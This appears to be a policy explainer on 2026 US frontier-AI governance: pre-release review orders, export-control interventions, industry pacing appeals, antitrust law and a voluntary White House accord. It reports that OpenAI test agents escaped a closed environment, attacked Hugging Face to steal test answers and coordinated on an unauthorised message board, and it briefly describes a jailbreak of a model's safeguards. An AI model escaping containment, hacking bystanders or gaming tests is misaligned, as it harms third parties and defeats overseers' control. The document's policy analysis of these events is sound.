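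So the record fits a government that opposes limits on American development but accepts limits on exports and purchases, though Trump loosened the chip limits when he saw a commercial or diplomatic reason to do so. Export powers can also affect American developers. In June 2026, an order under these powers forced Anthropic to switch off two models. The order restricted access to finished models but did not stop the company from training new ones.

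The November rule is nevertheless based on the idea, shared by supporters of pacing, that restricting computing power can slow the development of advanced models. It also requires data centres to know who their customers are and who owns them. A government would need much of the same information to check whether its own companies were keeping to a limit on training.

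## Spring and summer 2026: a voluntary review of new models

The 2025 action plan relied on developers to cooperate with government testers, but it did not settle which models they should submit or how long the tests could take. In the spring of 2026 the administration drafted an order for a voluntary review, which would have given the government up to 90 days to review the models most capable of hacking. Trump called off the signing, and in June he signed a version that kept the review voluntary but cut the period to 30 days.

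### Alarm over hacking

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI announced its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) credits the two models with reshaping the administration's approach to AI by drawing attention to the danger to critical infrastructure.

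The government already had some access to unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to testing in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later made similar agreements with CAISI, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The draft order would mostly have extended these arrangements and coordinated the agencies involved, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein's *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026). They report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was among those in the administration who took the risk seriously and wanted Trump to sign.

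### The signing that Trump called off

Outsiders know the draft only from leaked copies and press reports. Most of its seven pages dealt with the government's own computer defences. The disputed part invited developers to show the government their most capable models before release. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, based on a leaked copy, gives the period as up to 90 days. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported "at least 90 days", a much heavier demand. Gizmodo's version is more likely to be right, because the order Trump eventually signed also sets a maximum.

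The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a ceremony on 21 May. It cancelled the event about three hours beforehand, by which time some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and thought it "could have been a blocker", according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026). He added that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that.

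David Sacks, who had stepped down as the White House's AI and crypto czar in March, had called Trump that morning. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, he passed on an industry worry that a voluntary review could become a licensing system, slow American companies and give China the lead. The *Washington Post* reported that Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had also called to argue against signing. Musk disputed this, saying that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign, and Meta said much the same about Zuckerberg, according to The Jakarta Post (2026). Semafor's sources nevertheless named all three men, and said they had found allies at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff.

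The order divided both the industry and Trump's supporters. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured it. Days before the planned ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 others from Trump's movement had urged him to make testing mandatory.

Trump was partly right about the lead. The delays would not add up from one model to the next, because a company could train its next model during the review. If China kept its pace, a full 90-day review would cut a six-month lead in released models by about three months, and a 30-day review would cut it by about one. The real delay would be shorter if the company ran its own final tests during the review.

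### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the shorter version on 2 June, without a ceremony. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up a review with these steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of how well a model can hack.
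2. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes this determination after consulting other officials. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the director sets the threshold, applies it to each model or does both.
3. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that the operators of important systems can find and repair weaknesses early.

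The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If partners then use it for a month before the developer releases it publicly, that release would come up to 60 days after the review began.

Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. The draft contained the same sentence, so the main change was the length of the review.

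| | Draft of May 2026 (known from leaks and press reports) | Order of 2 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of review | Up to 90 days before release | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Who decides which models it covers | The NSA would lead the classified benchmarking; reports also give the Treasury and CISA a part | The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials |
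| What a developer risks by refusing | No penalty | No penalty |

Mondaq calls the cut to 30 days a compromise between officials worried about security and those opposed to regulation. The cut gave defenders less time to prepare but did not change the review's voluntary status.

The order is also narrower than Biden's, whose reporting rules were not limited to cyberattacks. Trump's benchmark covers only hacking, so it would not cover a model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking.

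Anthropic called the order an important step for American leadership. OpenAI called it "an important step forward" but on the same day asked for further measures, including independent audits and mandatory CAISI testing of the most powerful models. The Decoder suspects that OpenAI was motivated by commercial interest as well as concern about safety, because large companies can afford mandatory reviews more easily than small ones.

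### Two interventions before the framework was ready

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed, Anthropic received the government's export-control order barring every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to switch the models off for everyone to comply.

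The government did not publish the order, and the fullest account of its reasons comes from Anthropic, which wanted it lifted. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. The technique was to ask the model to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, this revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already public and that other companies' models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

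In the weeks before Fable's launch, government testers had already joined Britain's AI Security Institute and private groups in spending thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards. Anthropic had therefore done roughly what developers were asked to do under the new order, but this gave it no protection.

Section 3(c) did not prevent the intervention either. It limits only what officials can do under that section, and another clause of the order preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) concludes that the Commerce Department most likely used the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018. Under that law, the department can send a company a private letter telling it that it needs a licence for a particular activity. The department had often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but it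 had never used one so broadly.

On 26 June the department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, Fortune (2026) reported. The department lifted the remaining controls four days later. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) said it was still unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the government.

By then, officials had also intervened in OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6. Two White House offices asked the company to give the model only to a small set of government-approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, though it said this was not how it preferred to release models. CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical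 experts in Washington to answer questions. The public got the model on 9 July, about two weeks after the approved partners did.

A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official rejected that description, telling Axios, "No such permission is required or granted" (*Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). That may be legally correct, but OpenAI received the request less than two weeks after Anthropic had lost two models overnight, and it had good reason to wonder what would happen if it refused.

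### An unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. The next day it showed the text to more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that officials did not let the companies scan or photograph the text, so participants have had to rely largely on memory. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

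Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes some of the framework's contents, based on accounts from people who attended the briefings. To be covered, a model must be closed, have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a risk to national security, though the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. During the review, the government must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which government employees can use it and log their access. Several officials share the work, and no single office is in charge.

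The framework excludes open-weight models, though the June order does not. A review before release would be especially useful for these models, because nobody can recall one once people have downloaded it. But the strongest open models are Chinese, and a voluntary American programme has little influence over their developers. Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy told Axios that this "was never going to be the right tool" for them (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

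No public list shows which companies have joined. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that in June the White House was still pressing Meta to submit its models, while OpenAI, Google and others were already doing so. The clearest confirmed case since August is OpenAI's Astra. Sam Altman told Axios that the administration had reviewed the model before release, and that the process was voluntary, "but we of course did it" (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). OpenAI also disclosed delays to Astra, which were the company's own decision.

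The public may also learn less from government testing. Officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies carried out the June order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

### A short review, and no power to refuse

Supporters of the final order value its speed. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who thought even the 90-day version was worth its drawbacks, acknowledge that a company that takes part will release its model later than one that doesn't. In a voluntary programme, a long wait therefore discourages the companies whose cooperation the government needs. The two also doubted that CAISI had enough staff for long reviews. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit, had pointed out that developers recently released six models in three months. At that rate, testers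 would have six models under review at any time if each review took 90 days, and two if each took 30.

In its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House argued more broadly that government should partner with innovators and not stifle them. Victoria Espinel, who heads the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, welcomed the order as a "voluntary and phased approach" in TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026). Cooperation clearly helps when the government and developers want the same thing, as they do when a new model finds flaws in hospital or banking software. The government learns early what the model can do, and defenders can start repairs before attackers get it.

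The order includes no procedure for resolving disagreements between testers and developers. If the testers conclude on day 30 that a model is too dangerous to release, the developer can still release it the next day. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected in Fortune (2026) to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Several members of Congress have since proposed mandatory reviews.

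Other critics think the government has too much power over releases. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the White House was building a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University quoted by Gao, thinks a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a threat to national security.

McGuire and Thierer can both be right. The order gives nobody the power to block a model, but the government has shown that it can block one anyway, under an export law and without publishing its reasons. A developer can't tell in advance what would lead the government to block a model, or point to a standard it has met. Five Democratic senators complained about this before the August meeting and asked the White House to explain its criteria and its action against Anthropic. Anthropic accepts that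 the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants Congress to create a transparent process for doing so.

Neither the order nor the two interventions limited training. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, so a company can use a dangerous model internally for months before the review starts. In July, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests, a stage that a review of nearly finished models would miss. The framework also has no process for publicly reporting such incidents. In the autumn, NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, issued ten practices with the NSA and CISA for incidents during training and testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists notifying the government among the recommended steps, but all ten are voluntary.

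## September 2026: company heads ask for a slower pace

The attack on Hugging Face did most to prompt the September appeal. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could attack software, in an environment that was supposed to be closed. About 1,200 agents got out, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face to try to steal the answers to the test, and the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol.

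Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own test, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 test runs and reported that its models had broken into three organisations, and Meta and Google later disclosed attacks by their own models, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

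### The July letter and a resignation

*Pacing the Frontier*, the letter from employees of frontier developers, appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack. By the next day 1,224 people had signed it. They wrote that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked "the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They wanted the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

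The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but Elon Musk's company was absent. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) estimates that about one in ten Anthropic employees had signed by the first evening, compared with one in 30 at OpenAI and one in 50 at Google DeepMind. These shares are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, thought the signatories were "softpedaling". If engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapse, he argued, someone would close it at once. thezvi replied that the vague wording was needed to get so many signatures. It also means the signatures reveal less about what the signatories support. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many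 of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause.

Pressure grew in September, when the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the companies to work together on pacing. In their letter of 4 September, published on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), they said they thought this was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. A few days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Sharma's *From AI race to AI brakes* (2026) reported that another Anthropic employee, Jon Benton, had recently left, complaining that AI companies were underinvesting in safety. The resignations made it harder to dismiss the worry as one only outsiders felt, though they added no new evidence about the models.

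### Amodei's two reasons and three steps

Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He had long argued that a careful company could start a "race to the top", in which rivals compete on safety as well as ability. He still believed this, but now thought companies also had to improve their models more slowly.

His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Two months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, which supports this for at least one company.

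The second was the attack on Hugging Face. It did little damage, but Amodei argued that a group of more capable agents that disregarded their instructions in the same way could cause a catastrophe. He worried that within six to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is a personal forecast, and it depends partly on defenders, who can use the same models to find and repair flaws. He advised other companies to act as if the incident had happened to them.

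Amodei had thought the models of 2023 too weak for a pause to be useful. He now called current ones "an almost endless gold mine of insight", so he expected extra time to help if companies spent it on safety research. He proposed three steps, which need not come in strict order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer admits a team of them to check whether it keeps its safety promises and to report incidents.
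2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other is complying.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The second step would do most to slow frontier AI development, but no company can take it alone. Holland & Knight suggests it might be a checkpoint, at which a model that exploits software flaws above a certain success rate would have to pass set safety tests before its developer could train it further. Companies could also agree to limit the computing power they use in training, or how much AI research they let AI systems do.

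### What the other company heads endorsed

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The details of what they endorsed differ.

Sam Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". He called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He also welcomed federal safety standards but did not think the company had to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption, according to Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). On the same day he said OpenAI would not go public in 2026, which removed one source of pressure to grow quickly. He said going public would be "ill-advised" amid the concern about safety, International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reported.

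Musk wrote "Dario is right" and reshared an interview in which he had proposed that competitors examine each other's models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed to the "right path forward" and linked it to his own plan for an industry-wide standards body, which would also test models before release. Reviewing models in these ways would not necessarily slow frontier development. In the statements the press quoted, none of the three named a rate of progress, a limit on computing power or a starting date, and the most definite promise was Altman's agreement to accept evaluators.

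Mark Zuckerberg responded without endorsing the appeal. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, he argued that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because nobody will buy a dangerous product. That incentive works when the buyer suffers the harm, but in July most of the agents ran on a model that was never for sale, and the company they attacked was a bystander.

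### Answers from Washington

Trump and Speaker Mike Johnson both answered with the race argument. Trump said "whoever wins AI, wins", and Johnson said China would overtake the United States. Trump also blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger. A week after the essay, he again rejected calls for regulation but said he was forming an AI task force and would appoint an AI czar, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026). In their short replies, neither man addressed Amodei's claim that American companies could slow model development and stay ahead by keeping advanced chips from China.

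Among Democrats, Barack Obama and Kamala Harris called for public oversight, according to Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War*.

Officials who enforce competition law were more suspicious of the companies' motives. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said on 15 September that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption together. He thought they wanted barriers that would protect them from new competitors. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Two days later, according to Perlman's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* (2026), another senior US official was more open and said enforcers needed to hear more about joint safety work before deciding whether it was a problem.

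### Slowing down without permission

David Sacks responded that if Anthropic and OpenAI think AI is advancing too quickly, they can slow down themselves, because they lead the field and need nobody's permission. He called the two companies a duopoly and their request for an exemption a pretext for building a cartel, according to Clubic.

Sacks is right about the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, covers agreements, so it does not apply to a company that decides by itself to train less.

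Commercial competition makes it difficult for one company to slow down alone, because leading American developers are often only a few months apart. If a company three months ahead of its nearest rival postponed its next model by six weeks, it would lose about half its lead. A second six-week delay would use up the rest, and the rival would then set the pace. In June, Anthropic wrote that a company pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" without giving the world a better way to decide what to do next. Felstead (2026) quotes this passage in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* and agrees that a lone pause would accomplish little.

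Sacks's suggestion would work better if both leading companies slowed down at the same time, which they could do without an agreement. One could announce that it was slowing and let evaluators confirm it, and the other could then independently decide to do the same. Courts do not normally treat similar behaviour by rivals as proof of an agreement. But neither company could ask the other for a promise, so each would have to accept that the other might speed up again at any time. Companies close behind would also have to hold back, or they would soon take the lead.

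Sacks's suggestion also fits badly with his statement that every month of America's lead over China counts. If Anthropic and OpenAI hold that lead, a voluntary slowdown would shorten it as much as a compulsory one. He could reply that other American companies would take the lead. America would then lose little of its lead over China, but frontier development would hardly slow down either.

### Why the law distrusts agreements to slow down

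The example of two bakeries shows why agreements to produce less are suspect. Each bakery sells 100 loaves a day at $3 a loaf. A loaf costs $2 to make, so each bakery earns $100 a day. If they agree to bake 80 loaves each and the price rises to $4, each earns $160, while customers get 40 fewer loaves and pay a third more for the rest. An agreement to improve AI models more slowly could have a similar effect. Every company would save money on training, and none would have to worry about losing customers to a rival's better model.

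Courts assess most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and plain limits on output, as illegal per se, meaning they condemn the agreement without considering its justification. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks a formal agreement to pause could be illegal per se, because competitors would be promising to stop developing and releasing products.

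Safety may not be an adequate defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that barred members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that competition would lead to cheap, dangerous engineering. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", since Congress had decided that competition was good for the public.

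Antitrust authorities have also challenged agreements about the pace of technology before. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and the industry settled without admitting it. More recently the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because they had worked together on cleaner engines and then agreed not to do better than the law required. Those companies were accused of delaying something that protected the public, whereas AI companies that agreed to a slower pace would be delaying something that might endanger it. A court could give weight to that difference, but the AI companies would still be competitors agreeing to hold back development.

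David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks the law already leaves room for safety agreements. He argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run, and that safety agreements are protected by the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which lets rivals accept a restriction that a legitimate joint project reasonably needs. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, told Clubic that the companies had made this defence harder by talking about a slowdown. He said they could have presented a joint safety protocol and treated delayed releases as a side effect.

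Better wording would help only if it matched what the companies were doing. A shared test for models that can attack software is a joint project, and delaying a model that fails the test is a consequence of that project. A general promise to train less is harder to describe as part of a joint project, and Amodei had written in bold type that companies must slow down.

The most detailed design for a joint pause is Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing*. A developer tests its models for dangerous abilities. If one fails, the developer stops work on it and the others stop work on similar models, until someone has investigated the danger and dealt with it. Felstead finds that the legal risk varies with the way in which companies commit themselves:

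| How companies commit to pausing | Antitrust risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Low | There is no agreement |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who triggers pauses | Medium | One company's failed test can hold back another's product |
| All sign one agreement | High | A court might treat it as a plain limit on output |
| A statute requires the pause | Very low | Obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

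The option in the top row carries little legal risk but leaves every company free to continue. The duty to notify rivals, the checks and the penalties for cheating would make an agreed pause reliable, but they would also be the clearest evidence that competitors had agreed to limit output.

### Waivers and review letters

Amodei wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Such a waiver would help companies compare test results and warn each other about dangerous behaviour, but it might not let them agree to do less training. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, and that the administration dismissed the bid as "moat-digging".

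A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The company describes what it wants to do with its rivals, and the department says whether it currently intends to sue. In July 2020 the department told six drugmakers that it would not challenge their plan to share information about factories and raw materials for COVID-19 antibody treatments, as long as they did not discuss prices. This is an encouraging precedent for sharing safety information, but the drugmakers wanted to increase production, not slow it. A letter also doesn't bind state attorneys general or customers, who can still sue, or courts, which can still rule against the company.

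Existing laws offer some firmer protection. The Defense Production Act, which Biden used for his reporting rules, lets the President approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The Attorney General must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work. Trump could try to use this law to approve an agreement on pacing if he wanted a slowdown. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason, which weighs its effects on competition, and can limit damages. Holland & Knight considers this protection only partial, and the law was not written for companies that agree to do less research.

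The companies may not need a new law for testing and sharing information. Several antitrust experts pointed out to The Indian Express that US authorities have already said companies may share information about cybersecurity. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety and said OpenAI had been doing so with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Clear guidance would still help, since lawyers may advise against even useful cooperation when the rules are uncertain. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes this problem. An article in Lawfare proposed that the Justice Department and the FTC promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The two agencies have since opened an inquiry into guidance on cooperation between competitors.

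### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, and that this makes a subscription worth less. They want an injunction and triple damages on behalf of subscribers nationwide.

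According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs argue that the companies made their agreement publicly, with Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. They rely on public statements and press reports. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent. They do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are false, or object to a company slowing down by itself.

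On the public evidence, the plaintiffs' case looks weak. The replies show that the company heads shared an opinion, but none of them accepted a particular limit, and their only fairly definite shared commitment concerned evaluators. The plaintiffs also cite the July letter, but US law generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government to act. The plaintiffs would have to show that an agreement made products improve more slowly, which could hardly have happened within six days. Lehane's remark about several weeks of joint work could be more useful to them, because it gives them a reason to ask what the companies discussed.

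Even a weak case can discourage companies from cooperating. Triple damages could be very large for a product with many subscribers, and Felstead warns that a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation whether or not the company would win. The state legislators who asked the companies to work together on pacing could not protect them from a federal lawsuit.

### What companies have done alone

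Anthropic announced the clearest voluntary delay in late November. In his second essay, Amodei wrote that the company had raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training its next generation of models, so it moved the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

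Anthropic is using the time partly to protect its model weights and to improve alignment, or how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It also set up isolated computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems.

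This delays the start of training, which is better evidence of restraint than a delayed release. Anthropic also announced it soon after its stock market listing raised $81 billion, when new shareholders might have preferred speed. But six weeks is short compared with the year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the danger. Anthropic set the new standards itself and will decide when it has met them. Some of the work would also serve its commercial interests, since stolen weights would help its competitors.

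On 28 September, OpenAI stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, KTVU reported. It had earlier paused training after the attack on Hugging Face, which Altman described as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios. Both interruptions followed specific problems with OpenAI's models, whereas Anthropic presented its delay as a precaution.

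Amodei reported in November that Anthropic had also begun working with embedded evaluators. The accord that six companies signed with Trump in September encourages similar steps across the industry. Under Anthropic's plan, evaluators get desks, badges and company laptops, with permissions mostly comparable to those of its internal risk teams. They are supposed to examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. This could reveal problems much earlier than a review before release, and it might help rivals believe a company that says it has slowed down. METR's November estimate of Anthropic's speed gives some idea of what evaluators can learn from inside, since no one could have worked it out from public statements.

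Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors leaves out an important difference. The evaluators are in Anthropic's offices because Anthropic invited them, whereas bank supervisors work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its conduct, and the bank cannot send them away.

### Who should choose the pace

Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to the whole arrangement, writing that "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" should not write the rules for such an important technology. Gomez runs a smaller competitor, so he has an interest in the outcome, but the conflict of interest he describes is real. The people who would choose the pace own shares in the companies, know much more about the models than the public, and could agree on limits that suit their own products. For example, a company ahead in coding might accept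 strict limits on biology but resist any on automated research. Nick Rowley, the lead lawyer in the *Buist* case, likewise told The Korea Times that private agreements between profit-seeking companies should not control AI safety.

This objection is a reason to give the decision to a public body, but it does not show that the present pace is right, because the same few people chose that pace too. Amodei himself wants government to set requirements for every frontier developer, and he wrote in September that society must have a say in how people use the technology. Some of his competitors' employees also want the public to decide. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, wrote that democratic processes, not individual companies, should set the pace of progress. He wanted developers to start by disclosing more about how they train their models and use them internally, since voters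 and legislators cannot make that decision without the information.

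## The White House Accord and what it binds

On 29 September 2026, seventeen days after Amodei published his essay, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promise to monitor their models and to let outsiders check the monitoring. They accept no limit on how fast they improve the models, how much computing power they use for training or how much AI research they hand over to AI systems. "Super Intelligence" here means all AI. According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), an executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence", and for now the two have the same legal meaning.

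### Four layers of control

The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. Each company promises "four layers of controls and audits":

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that they do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
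2. **An internal team.** Staff check that the controls work and that the company repairs any faults.
3. **An outside check.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".
4. **The board.** An independent committee of directors receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they find.

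The promise about hacking covers the kind of failure that led to the attack on Hugging Face in July. The first layer also applies during training, whereas the voluntary review Trump set up in June covers models nearly ready for release.

The companies agreed to meet regularly to write shared standards. They also said, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," which doesn't commit anyone to supporting such a law.

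The chief executives of Anthropic (Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Zuckerberg), Nvidia (Huang) and xAI (Musk) signed the Accord, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company. The White House now lists xAI as SpaceX. Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and two Palantir executives attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The Accord therefore leaves out Amazon and Microsoft, which both train their own large models and have the money and chips to compete at the frontier.

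Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but courts cannot enforce it as they can a constitution. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the Accord includes no penalties, no agency to supervise the companies and no government certification.

### What would happen after a bad audit

Suppose in March 2027 an external auditor discovers that a company's monitoring would miss agents that escape from their test environment. The auditor tells the board committee, which must make sure the company fixes the fault. In the meantime, the company may keep training a larger model, and the Accord does not require it to inform the government or the public. If the managers think the fault is minor and the committee agrees, the auditor has no one else to appeal to under the Accord.

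Each company decides what its controls are, because the signatories promised "robust" controls without defining them. Its own staff, its directors and an outsider it chooses do the checking. Nobody can compel a company under the Accord, and one that dropped the whole arrangement would face only some embarrassment. The Accord is therefore a voluntary commitment, although under it more people inside and around each company would know if something was wrong.

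Listed companies control their accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board. But financial auditors work from shared accounting rules, and a separate body inspects those who audit listed companies. Congress set up that body after the 2001 collapse of Enron, an energy company whose auditor had approved misleading accounts. The Accord has no equivalent of the shared rules or the inspection body. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal, under the question "Who audits the AI auditors?" The firm she runs sells accredited AI assurance and could gain business from stricter requirements for auditors, but the history of accounting suggests the question is a good one.

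The Accord is stronger on supervision than the White House commitments of 2023, but weaker on openness. The earlier pledges concentrated on testing models before release and did not provide for an outsider to check a company's controls or for a board committee to follow up. But in 2023 the companies promised to publish reports on their models, share information about risks with governments and protect unreleased weights from theft, and the Accord includes none of these promises. The Biden administration called its pledges a first step towards binding obligations, while the signatories of 2026 wrote only that a law "may make sense". Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir joined the earlier pledges but not the Accord. Of the Accord's six companies, only xAI had not joined the earlier pledges.

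### Supporters and critics

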